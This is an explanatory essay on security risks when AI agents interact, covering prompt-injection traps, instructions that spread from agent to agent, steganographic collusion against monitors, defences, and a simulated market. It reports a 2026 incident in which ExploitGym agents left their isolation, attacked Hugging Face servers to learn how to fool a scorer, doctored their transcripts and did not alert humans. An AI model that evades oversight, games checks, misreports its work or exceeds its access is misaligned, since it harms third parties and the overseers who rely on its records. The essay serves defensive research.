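Suppose an assistant mishandles one message in 1,000. A user who sends it ten ordinary messages a day will see a failure about once every 100 days. An attacker who tries 1,000 different messages has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), even without learning from unsuccessful attempts. Once a message works, the attacker can send it to everyone whose assistant runs on the same model. Even an accurate average failure rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage to expect.

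Security engineers assume an intelligent adversary and ask what is the worst it could do. If attackers have taken over several computers in a network, engineers normally assume that a single powerful attacker controls them all. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) suggests that a similar assumption may suit AI agents, since agents that collude can pool what they know and recruit other agents.

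### Harm from a system and harm to it

Safety concerns the harm a system causes, and security concerns the harm somebody does to the system. A delivery robot running over a pedestrian's foot is a safety problem, while a thief reprogramming the robot to bring parcels to his own house is a security problem. The two often occur together, because an attacker may take over an agent to harm someone else with it.

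In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva distinguish attacks on the interactions between agents from accidents in them. In one of their examples of an accident, agents running a laboratory release a dangerous pathogen because they fail to coordinate on biosafety standards. An attacker could cause the same release by giving one agent a false instruction. A clearer shared procedure might well prevent the accident, but an attacker would look for gaps in it.

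The right defense also depends on where a harmful goal came from. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish agents whose operators gave them the goal, agents that acquired it in training, and agents that chose harmful means to a general goal set by a person. The damage may look identical, but restricting who can use the agent helps only against a hostile operator, while a goal acquired in training calls for different training. Their definition of multi-agent security covers all of these cases, including harm with no attacker. This is broader than the usual meaning of "security", and defenders who normally plan around an attacker's aims can't do so in cases without one.

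### A threat model for one assistant

Engineers can't protect everything against an attacker who can do anything, so they write a threat model, which states who might attack a system, what those attackers can do, what they want and what the system must protect. They usually sort what must be protected into confidentiality (only the right people can read something), integrity (nobody can alter it unnoticed) and availability (legitimate users can get it when they need it).

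Suppose an assistant arranges meetings and travel for a user called Alice. It reads her e-mail and calendar, pays for bookings with her card, and exchanges messages with other people's assistants.

| Part of the threat model | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|
| Assets: what needs protection | Her private e-mail, an accurate calendar, her money, and her ability to use the assistant at all |
| Adversaries: who might attack, and why | A fraudster after the card, a competitor after her plans, a hotel that wants her to overpay |
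| Entry points: how an attack could arrive | Messages from other agents, web pages, shared documents, the assistant's own stored notes |
| Trust boundaries: where something passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust | Where an outside message reaches the model, where a decision becomes a payment, where private facts enter a reply |

The threat model should also list what it leaves out, such as a thief who picks up Alice's unlocked phone, so that other people can object if the list is wrong. For example, another person's assistant belongs among the possible adversaries even if Alice trusts its owner, because an attacker could take control of an assistant that was honest the day before.

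Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues with a travel-planning assistant. The researchers gave the assistant three filters. One checked incoming messages, one withheld personal data the task did not require, and one reviewed each action before the assistant took it. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%, and attacks that deleted calendar entries fell from 45% to zero. The system built its filters automatically from simulated conversations, some of them hostile, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks that don't resemble the simulated ones.

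*AI Agent Traps* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, gives a fuller list of entry points. A trap is hostile content that an attacker places in a web page or other digital resource to exploit the agents that read it, without altering the model itself (Security Boulevard, *The Web Is Full of Traps*, 2026). The paper sorts traps by what they attack: the agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory, its actions, the dynamics among several agents, or the human supervisor (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*). The supervisor is easy to overlook, but if Alice approves every payment, an attacker can get one approved by misleading her.

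Franklin has said that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept. A proof of concept shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it occurs or how well it works against an agent with good defences.

### Hostile instructions that spread

An attack on one agent becomes much more serious if that agent passes it on. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents in a team typically carry out a coordinating agent's orders without checking them independently. An attacker who compromises one agent can exploit this trust without access to the channels between agents, because the compromised agent spreads the hostile instruction in its normal messages.

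A hostile instruction can spread between AI agents that never message each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated workplaces and households in which each person had a private assistant. The assistants shared no memory and could not contact one another, but they read and wrote documents that their users passed around, such as a report that one person's assistant summarises and a colleague's assistant later reads. The researchers planted a hostile instruction in one document. In the larger simulations, it reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, through chains of up to eight steps.

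These figures are for a determined attacker, which is appropriate for a worst-case test. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, then tested it on tasks, documents and hostile goals they had not used in the tuning. But the people and documents were synthetic, and the main version of the attack needed assistants with open access to the internet. Without that access, the instruction had to pass through the assistants' own summaries and paraphrases, and it degraded with every step.

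Whether an outbreak grows or dies out depends on how many new cases each case causes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) borrows this measure, the reproduction number, from research on computer worms and gives a simple version for agents:

R = k × p,

where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the probability that a reader both obeys the hostile instruction and passes it on. If 20 agents read each message and 10% of them pass the instruction on, R is 2. One compromised agent leads to 2 more, then 4, then 8, and the twentieth round alone would add about a million. (Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a single altered image could reach up to a million agents.) If a rate limit cuts the number of readers to 5, R falls to 0.5. The whole outbreak then averages 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 agents, including the first, although no agent has become any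 better at recognising a hostile instruction.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) splits the number into more factors, which helps a defender decide where to act. Suppose a compromised agent contacts 10 others a day and stays active for 5 days. Of its messages, 80% arrive, 10% of those succeed, and half of the successes have a lasting effect. The agent then causes

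10 × 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2

new cases. Isolating agents reduces the contacts, and quarantining suspicious files reduces the deliveries. Starting every agent from a fixed state that it can't change makes lasting effects rarer. Faster detection shortens the active period, and cutting it from five days to two would be enough here, because the result falls to 0.8.

Both calculations are much too simple because they assume that each agent falls for the attack independently. A message that fools one copy of a model will probably fool most other copies, so an average of 10% could mean that one message in ten fools nearly every agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that real agents share servers and passwords, and that defenders react during an outbreak, so it doesn't present its own calculated values as forecasts.

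Harm can also spread through agents that nobody has compromised. If one hostile agent posts a false report, honest trading agents may act on it and move a price, and other agents may then react to the new price. Repairing the hostile agent won't undo the trades or the price change, though a circuit breaker may interrupt the chain of reactions.

### Attacks divided among many agents

Some attacks require many agents. In a denial-of-service attack, many machines send so many requests that a website can't serve its real users. Agents could do the same, or could each collect a fragment of information that looks harmless until someone combines the fragments. Limits on individual accounts won't stop either attack if every agent stays below them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that a similar overload can happen by accident, when a coordinating agent assigns too many other agents to a legitimate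 goal.

Psychologists have found that people tend to treat repeated claims as though they came from independent sources. Ten agents that recommend the same investment can therefore seem like ten independent sources, even if one fraudster runs them all.

An attacker can also split a harmful task among systems that each appear to do nothing wrong. In a 2024 experiment that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, Jones and colleagues tried to get insecure code from Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but refused harmful requests, and a weaker model without working safeguards. Either model alone produced the code less than 3% of the time, but the two together produced it 43% of the time. Both models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The stronger model's developer still faces the same problem, because a request can look innocent to anyone who can't see what the other model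 is doing.

Attacks in which agents communicate secretly are the hardest to detect. Agents can do this through steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a polite e-mail. In experiments by Motwani and colleagues, language models passed hidden messages to each other while an equally capable model monitored them. They had not been trained to do this, and larger models did it better. For some methods, a mathematical proof shows that text containing a hidden message is statistically indistinguishable from normal text, so no reader could detect the message. An AI system could use hidden messages to collude with the system that is supposed to check its work.

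One defence is to have another model reword every message to try to destroy any hidden content. Researchers tested this on a team of agents that writes simple computer games. The team fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts without rewording, but in only 4 with it, or 3 when the rewording took account of the context. Some hidden channels still survived. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that high-stakes systems can't rely on detection alone and also need limits on how much harm agents could do while conspiring unnoticed.

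### What the standard defences stop, and what they cost

Least privilege, the oldest such limit, means giving each agent only the access its task requires. Alice's assistant needs to know when she is free, but often not what her appointments are about. If it sees only her free times, an attacker who takes it over can steal less, but the assistant also can't suggest moving the less important of two meetings. The principle is harder to apply to general-purpose agents, because nobody knows beforehand what access a task will require. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent that can both read a file and send messages can leak the file. Judging whole sequences of actions, instead of one action at a time, is still an open research problem.

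Under zero trust, an agent has to prove its identity and permission with every request, even inside an organisation's own network, and all its traffic is encrypted. This stops a compromised agent from moving freely between systems. But every check takes time, and agents that treat each other as possible threats may stop cooperating.

Agents can become more cautious without becoming less cooperative. Peigné and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemical research facility run by seven agents, one of which spread hostile instructions that could lead to an explosion. They gave the agents a "vaccine", an invented memory of safely refusing such an instruction. The share of runs without an explosion rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, and to 90.0% when the memory also included warning colleagues. The agents still accepted about 87% of requests that were unusual but harmless. Written safety instructions alone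 balanced security and helpfulness less well. A real laboratory would need stronger protection than the better vaccine, since one run in ten still ended in an explosion.

Zero-trust security depends on knowing who is making each request. Many agents now log in with their user's account or an account that several services share, so the records can't show whether a user or the user's agent made a payment, or which of several agents made it. A separate, verified identity for each agent would help. If every identity led back to a real owner, it would also be harder for one person to pose as a thousand customers or plant a false bid in an auction.

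But traceable identities would let outsiders see whom Alice's assistant deals with, which could reveal her illnesses, debts or plans to change jobs. Verified identity can also help attackers. It usually relies on cryptographic keys, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that colluding agents could use the same keys to confirm that a hidden message came from an accomplice.

Once agents have identities, a tamper-evident log can record what each of them did. In a common design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone alters an entry, it no longer matches the code stored in the next one. This exposes later changes, but it can't show that an entry was true when an agent wrote it. Detailed logs of a large network also take up a huge amount of storage and contain private data about everyone the agents dealt with.

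Nobody can check every entry, and attackers will avoid any routine they can predict. Game theorists model this as a security game, in which the defender checks at random and assumes the attacker knows the odds and will respond as well as possible. Los Angeles International Airport adopted such a system in the 2000s. Suppose a fraudster gains 10 from a false booking that nobody checks and loses 40 if an inspector catches it. Checking a random fifth of bookings makes the fraudster's average gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, so any higher rate makes the fraud unprofitable. This assumes the fraudster has something to lose, and one who can replace a blocked agent for free will keep trying.

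Isolation keeps agents away from anything they could damage or infect. An operator can run them in a closed environment, divide a network into sections, or switch agents off in an emergency. Strict limits on outgoing traffic would have removed the main mechanism that *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested. But an assistant needs outside access for tasks such as booking a flight, so developers are tempted to leave that access unrestricted. OpenClaw, the agent software in that study, has web access on by default and no list of approved public sites. Closed environments can also fail, as one did in July 2026 before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

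When other defences fail, incident reporting can limit the damage elsewhere. If one company reports the message that misled its assistant, others can block it and cancel any stolen passwords. This has to happen quickly, because cancelling a password prevents further misuse but doesn't undo earlier leaks. A report may also expose customers' data, embarrass the company or show other criminals how to carry out the attack. Each company therefore benefits from the others' reports but bears the risks of its own, a prisoner's dilemma like the one their agents face. Because reports come only after an attack, testing agents from different developers together might reveal weaknesses earlier, but the SIPRI essay found no framework that required or enabled laboratories to do this.

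### When ordinary text can give orders

Most of these defences come from conventional software, which tries to keep instructions separate from data. An e-mail program can display the words "delete everything" without deleting anything. A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of an e-mail as text, and may act on either. An attacker may therefore be able to direct the model by sending an e-mail, without exploiting a programming error or stealing a password. Filtering out suspicious phrases offers limited protection, because the attacker can word the same instruction in many ways.

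CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, tries to restore the separation. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads outside material but can't use any tools. An ordinary program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and applies fixed security rules before every action. If a message tells Alice's assistant to send her files to a stranger, it may fool the second model, but that model can't send anything. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard set of tests and completed a comparable share of the tasks.

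The design works best when the plan can be completed before the assistant reads any messages. If Alice says "reply to the other assistant and agree on a price", the right next step depends on what the other assistant writes. Agents that negotiate are usually in this position. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider protecting whole multi-agent systems against hostile text an open problem.

Agents can also leak private information without being attacked or breaking rules about who may open which file. Suppose a clinic's records agent writes a summary for a scheduling agent that has no access to medical records. If the records agent writes that a patient needs the first appointment after chemotherapy, it reveals the diagnosis. A rule that protects only the original record won't protect everything an agent might write after reading it.

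### When a verified agent behaves badly

A digital signature can prove that a message came from Bob's assistant, but not that Bob would approve of it, because an attacker may have redirected the assistant. A good record offers only limited reassurance, since an attacker can have an agent behave well for months before committing fraud in a large transaction.

Finding out who was responsible for a failure gets harder each time one agent hands work to another. Researchers have methods for dividing credit among members of a team, for instance by estimating how the result would have changed without each member. These methods assume that the agents cooperate and report honestly. A hostile agent can disguise its contribution, and an investigator who overlooks a software fault may blame an honest agent for it.

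It makes more sense to ask a person to approve only the actions that nobody can undo than to ask about every action. Asking about every action would catch some bad decisions, but people who supervise automated systems get tired of alerts and come to trust whatever the system recommends. Alice's assistant could move a meeting by itself, since she can move it back, but ask her before it sends a confidential file to a stranger.

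Bob may also have told his assistant to cheat. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that it would often obey, and it could pass every identity check while doing so. Security checks can miss problems even when owners are honest. The two agents that flood a shared computing queue have valid identities and permission to submit jobs, and no attacker has compromised them. A fixed quota would stop the flooding, but somebody has to decide each group's share, which can't be determined from a threat model.

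## Two cases that needed several disciplines at once

Specialists from several disciplines can study the same AI agents separately, or they can work jointly, each building on what the others find. Joint work is slower and harder to organise, so it is worthwhile only if it reveals something that separate analyses would miss. A simulated market and a real break-in give some idea of what it might reveal.

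### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft Research, in which some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. Neither side starts with all the facts. For example, the customer's agent doesn't know which restaurants have live music, and the restaurants' agents don't know the customer's budget.

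Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, and a purchase missing even one of them is worth nothing. A complete purchase is worth twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. A full match is worth $22, so an agent that finds one for $10 gains its customer $12. An agent that pays $9 at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses its customer $9. Because the cheapest offer can be a bad one, agents benefit from asking questions before they buy. Bansal and colleagues define consumer welfare as the sum of these gains and losses across all customers.

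They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several smaller open models. All the companies have since released newer models.

On the economic side, the study found that agents could largely overcome the missing information by talking to each other. With an ordinary search tool, the commercial models did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, several models came close to the highest possible welfare.

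Bansal and colleagues then raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. Extra options shouldn't hurt a buyer who can ignore them, yet welfare fell with every model they tried. It fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The text of Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the study, gives a smaller drop for GPT-5, from 2,000 to 1,400, but the chart beside it agrees with the paper.)

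A second question, whether order affects agents' choices, came from psychology. Agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. They favored the business that replied first rather than whatever came first in general, since a business's position in the search results made little difference to the leading models. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but that figure is rough. GPT-4.1's ratio among contractors was only 4.5, and the published percentages appear to come from about 15 choices per model.

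The security tests checked whether a dishonest business could use its own description to manipulate customers' agents. Some descriptions used old marketing tricks, including fake awards, fake reviews and warnings of food poisoning at competitors. Others contained text posing as a system instruction to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two of the small open models sent every payment to the dishonest business when its description contained a fake instruction, and the two small models were also swayed by fake awards and reviews.

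### How one finding changes another

The bias towards early offers may explain why more options made customers worse off. Suppose an agent accepts the first offer it gets, and every business it contacts is equally likely to reply first. If it contacts three businesses and two of them suit the customer, it chooses a suitable one two times in three. If a longer list leads it to contact ten businesses, and only the same two are suitable, that falls to one time in five. An agent that waited for all ten replies could still choose one of the suitable two.

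The psychological finding suggests that making the agent wait could be a simpler remedy than improving the search tool, which an economist might recommend from the welfare figures alone. Bansal and colleagues offer the psychological explanation as a hypothesis, and they also suspect that long lists confuse some models. Rerunning the test with agents that must collect several offers before paying would help distinguish the two explanations.

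Because of the same bias, an economist should expect weaker price competition. If one restaurant offers $12 after one second and another offers $9 after five, the cheaper one will usually lose the sale. Cutting prices wins few customers, so businesses gain more by spending money on faster replies. Prices could stay high without any collusion, and a regulator who tested only the sellers' pricing programs would find nothing wrong.

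It also changes the security analysis. A filter that removes hostile instructions won't stop a bad seller who simply replies quickly, since that breaks no rule. The filter could even do harm if the platform takes longer to screen messages from new businesses, because those businesses would then reply late and sell almost nothing, however good they are.

A platform could hold all offers for a few seconds and deliver them together. Some economists have proposed a similar rule for stock exchanges, to end the race for speed among traders. But offers delivered together still appear in some order, and one of the small models chose the last of three identical businesses 57% to 67% of the time. The platform would also have to shuffle the offers and retest the agents. An economist working alone could easily have recommended the delay without knowing about this second bias.

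Bansal and colleagues could make these connections because they studied all their questions using the same agents in the same market. Microsoft lists one contributor as an economist and most of the others as researchers or engineers, so we can't tell from their job titles how much training in psychology or security the team had. The team ran the welfare and manipulation tests separately, so we don't know how much customers would lose in a market that combined long lists, quick bad offers and dishonest sellers.

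We also don't know how much of this would happen in a real market. The simulation used invented customers and businesses, and real customers will often accept a restaurant that has most of what they want. No simulated customer came back, so a restaurant with a fake award never faced bad reviews or demands for refunds. The sellers also couldn't learn from one sale to the next, so the race to reply first is a prediction rather than an observed result.

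### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second case happened on real computer networks. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but many found a way to leave each other messages.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most or all of the rest ran on the publicly available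 GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

After reading the agents' reasoning, METR thought they had attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents already had a way to produce the expected answer, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported a different motive, that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test.

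METR's evidence includes 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. These numbers are approximate because an AI model classified the agents and METR had no time to check its work closely. OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. The agents' motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that wanted to know about the scorer.

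The table sets out what each discipline would ask about the incident.

| Discipline | Question | What the investigators found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | What could the agents reach, and why did nobody stop them sooner? | OpenAI traced the access and listed early alerts | Whether the new safeguards work; METR's inquiry excluded this |
| Economics | What did the scoring reward, or seem to reward? | Many tasks had no permitted solution, and agents feared a check that did not exist | How much of the behaviour came from rewards in training; only OpenAI examined this |
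| Psychology | How did the behaviour spread? | Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July | Whether agents copied each other or reacted separately to the same news |
| Game theory | Did each agent pursue its own score? | Agents shared discoveries freely, and some risked their own tasks for others | Whether agents from different developers would do the same |

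### What the separate answers miss

OpenAI had treated an earlier version of the problem as a security fault. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using an internal service as a message board. They saw no need to stop the test. After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI closed the weakness it had found, replaced the service with a fresh copy and restarted its tests on 7 July. Less than a day later, agents had found another way to leave each other messages.

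The repair closed one route, but the agents still had reasons to look for others. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An economist studying the scoring before the restart might have asked what an agent could gain by working honestly on a task it could not complete.

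The agents believed that neither honest work nor open cheating could succeed on such a task, and that only cheating that fooled the scorer had any chance. The prospect of a check normally discourages cheating, but here it led the agents to try to defeat a check that OpenAI hadn't even set up. A rule that gave credit for showing that a task was impossible would have offered them an honest way to succeed.

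Better scoring might not have been enough, though. OpenAI reports that agents had used improvised message boards since May, and that some training runs had rewarded models for going outside the limits of a task. It had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to unofficial channels. Agents with these habits might have misused the board even if every task had a solution.

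The attack spread in a way that resembles the conformity psychologists find in groups. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. But most of these agents ran on the same model, and they all read the same announcement that a way in existed, so each might have joined even if it had known nothing about the others.

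A psychologist would test this by showing some agents the announcement while hiding what the other agents were doing. METR could not run that experiment on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away after the incident. That was sensible for security, but it removed the best way to find out why the behaviour spread. Investigators who planned the response together could at least have discussed whether to keep a copy for tests in a more secure environment.

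The agents behaved more like a group with a shared goal than like players who each pursue their own score. Any agent could have read the board and left the work to others, but METR saw no such free-riding. Many of the agents that risked their own tasks believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose by helping, though a selfish agent would still have had no reason to help.

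All of these conclusions depend on records that the agents had tried to falsify. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The changes it detected were small and obvious tests, and the agents showed little interest in altering the record of their reasoning, which matters most for judging motive. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, because there was far too much for three people. Some of the attackers had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled its researchers. Anyone who studies the agents' motives therefore needs a security engineer's judgment of which records to trust.

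### Who investigated, and what one incident can support

OpenAI divided the work by subject. It said in a July update that CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping to check what the models had done on the networks, while METR and Redwood assessed the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine of its researchers. The published descriptions of this team mention no economist, game theorist or psychologist. The team still looked for free-riding, so investigators can ask a discipline's questions without having its specialists.

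The seven questions OpenAI and METR agreed on did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned remedies would work. METR had earlier called for independent investigators to examine both. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledged a full inquiry could take weeks or months. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI's account of the training is therefore the only one available, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in how people judge it.

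This was mostly parallel work, and OpenAI's report has separate chapters of lessons for security and for alignment. Many of the connections between incentives, habits and access appear only when someone reads the two reports side by side. That is some evidence that joint analysis helps, though such connections are easier to see in hindsight. Nobody has had a joint team and several separate teams investigate the same incident, so we can't say how much earlier a joint team would have noticed the danger.

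We also can't estimate from this incident how often AI agents will behave like this. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products use. By its own measurement, its models are over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Dividing the 700 attackers by the number of agents OpenAI started would not give a useful rate, because most agents may never have found the board. Those that did influenced one another, so the 700 are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to run whole groups of agents many times and include the groups in which nothing happened.

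## How the research has been organised and funded

Running groups of agents many times costs more than most university researchers can afford, and interpreting the results takes people from several fields. The research therefore needs funding, reusable software and a way to bring those people together. Computer scientists have studied interacting programs since the 1980s, but the organisations that fund research on the safety of such systems are only a few years old.

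### From distributed AI to cooperative AI

Researchers in distributed artificial intelligence held their first workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1980. They wanted several programs to solve problems that were too large or too scattered for one. In Reid Smith's contract net, from the same year, a program announces a task, other programs bid for it, and the announcer gives it to the best bidder. The programs all served the same owner, who had nothing to gain from false bids. In 1985, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth used game theory to study what deals programs with different goals would make.

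The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners name two other works of the 1980s as forerunners in their 2026 call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* described a mind made of many simple parts, and a collection edited by Bernardo Huberman compared large computer networks to ecosystems and markets. Little of this early work was about safety. The programs were narrow, and their developers could usually build them to cooperate.

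AI safety researchers turned to other disciplines for a different reason, which was that they needed help studying how people judge AI systems. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, discussed a safety method called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges which is right. The method works only if people can recognise the better argument, and work on the AI systems alone cannot establish whether they can. Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments in which people would play both debaters as well as the judge, and announced that OpenAI planned to hire social scientists to run them. Their proposal did not yet address AI systems that deal with each other on behalf of different people.

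Allan Dafoe and colleagues took up that subject in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Dafoe is a political scientist who had studied the causes of war, and most of his co-authors were machine learning researchers at DeepMind. They organised the field around what agents need to cooperate: to understand each other, communicate, make commitments, and have institutions such as norms and markets. Some of these problems were already familiar to economists and psychologists. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, was founded in 2021 with a $15 million philanthropic commitment.

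The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of awards, last updated in December 2024, contains twelve grants worth roughly $3 million in total. The first, of $500,000, helped Vincent Conitzer set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University for the game theory of advanced AI agents. The second, of £166,370, paid for the first postdoctoral researcher in a new group at Oxford. That researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt, later led the security section of Hammond's survey and the longer paper on open problems in multi-agent security, so a fairly small grant has influenced how people think about the subject. Another grant, of $134,175, paid for a 2023 contest to build agents that can cooperate with partners they have never met. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams.

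The foundation describes only one of the twelve projects as interdisciplinary. Tobias Gerstenberg, a psychologist, and Dorsa Sadigh, a computer scientist, received $500,000 to study when people think that one agent has helped or hindered another. They expect the answer to depend on what the agent caused and on what its actions reveal about its intentions. To test the role of causation, they simulate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and compare the results with human participants' judgments. Neither researcher could easily do the project alone, since it requires both capable agents and careful measurement of human judgment.

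The other projects also draw on outside ideas. One uses voting rules, and another applies methods from the study of complex systems to games about shared goods. But most of the recipients are computer scientists who learned the economics or game theory they needed. This is a cheap way to bring in a discipline, and it works well for theorems, which anyone who knows the mathematics can check. It probably works less well for experimental skills, which people mostly learn by running experiments with someone experienced.

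### A survey with 44 authors

The foundation also organises shared research agendas. The most influential is the survey by Hammond and colleagues, which grew out of discussions in 2023 with the British government body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Some of its case studies came from a hackathon held the same year. Its 44 authors list 30 institutions between them and comprise one lead author, six organisers, twelve major contributors, twelve minor contributors and thirteen advisers.

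The advisers include several authors known for work outside computer science, such as the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Computer scientists led most of the sections, including some on subjects usually associated with other disciplines. Nisarg Shah led the section on ethics, Michael Wellman the one on private information, and Hammond the one on collusion.

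But job titles are a poor guide to what these researchers know. Wellman has studied computerised markets for decades, and Shah works on voting and fair division, so both know a lot of economics. Economics and game theory are well represented in the survey because computer scientists have long worked on them. Psychology is less well represented. It has no section of its own, and findings about people appear mostly as comparisons.

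Hammond and colleagues say that their survey discusses the risks mainly from a technical perspective, partly because of their own expertise and partly to keep the project manageable, and they acknowledge that this perspective is limited. They also state that being an author does not imply agreement with every claim. That is reasonable for a paper with 44 authors, but it means the survey can't be taken as evidence that the disciplines agree with each other.

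The authors are also closely connected. Seven had received one of the foundation's twelve grants, and nine list Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic as an affiliation. A small network can agree on a vocabulary quickly, and other organisations now use this group's. The funders of the 2026 call name the survey as one of three works that inspired the call, and AISI refers economists to the survey for a longer list of problems. But people who already know each other may miss a problem that outsiders would easily see, and the thirteen advisers can correct this only if the others ask them the right questions.

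The survey recommends work on evaluation, technical remedies and collaboration with other fields. Its suggestions for collaboration include studying how regulators handle financial markets and how the law might assign responsibility for harm that no single system caused. These are good suggestions, but nobody has to act on them, and a lawyer or economist who does will need funding and usually a more precise question.

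### Questions written for one discipline

AISI has tried to supply both through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* explains that the institute divided its agenda into sets of questions by discipline, and advises readers to go straight to their own. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* includes sets on cryptography, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. According to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute deliberately chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates.

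One question AISI poses to economists is how much a supervisor can learn from an AI system that is trying to manipulate the supervisor. AISI suggests starting from a 2011 model of persuasion by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow.

Suppose an AI system writes changes to a program with the goal of getting its supervisor to approve as many as possible. Of every 100 changes, 30 are safe. The supervisor approves a change only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe, so without further information the supervisor approves none. With a perfect test, the supervisor would approve the 30 safe ones.

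Now suppose the AI system chooses the test, and the supervisor knows exactly how the test works. The system picks one that passes every safe change and 3 out of every 7 unsafe ones. The number of changes that pass is

30 + 70 × 3/7 = 30 + 30 = 60.

Half of these 60 changes are safe, so each one just meets the supervisor's standard, and the supervisor approves them all. Nobody has lied about the test, and the supervisor has drawn the right conclusion from the result. But the AI system has still doubled its approvals, and 30 of the approved changes are unsafe.

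AISI asks whether a supervisor could get more information by restricting the form of the messages it receives. In this example, the supervisor could insist on choosing the test. That is harder when only the AI system understands the work well enough to design a test.

The main advantage of writing questions this way is that an economist can start on such a problem without knowing how a language model works. But the economist may solve the problem as written without anyone checking whether real models behave like the sender in it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* partly addresses this risk by offering grant holders support from the institute's own alignment team, including a researcher they can discuss ideas with.

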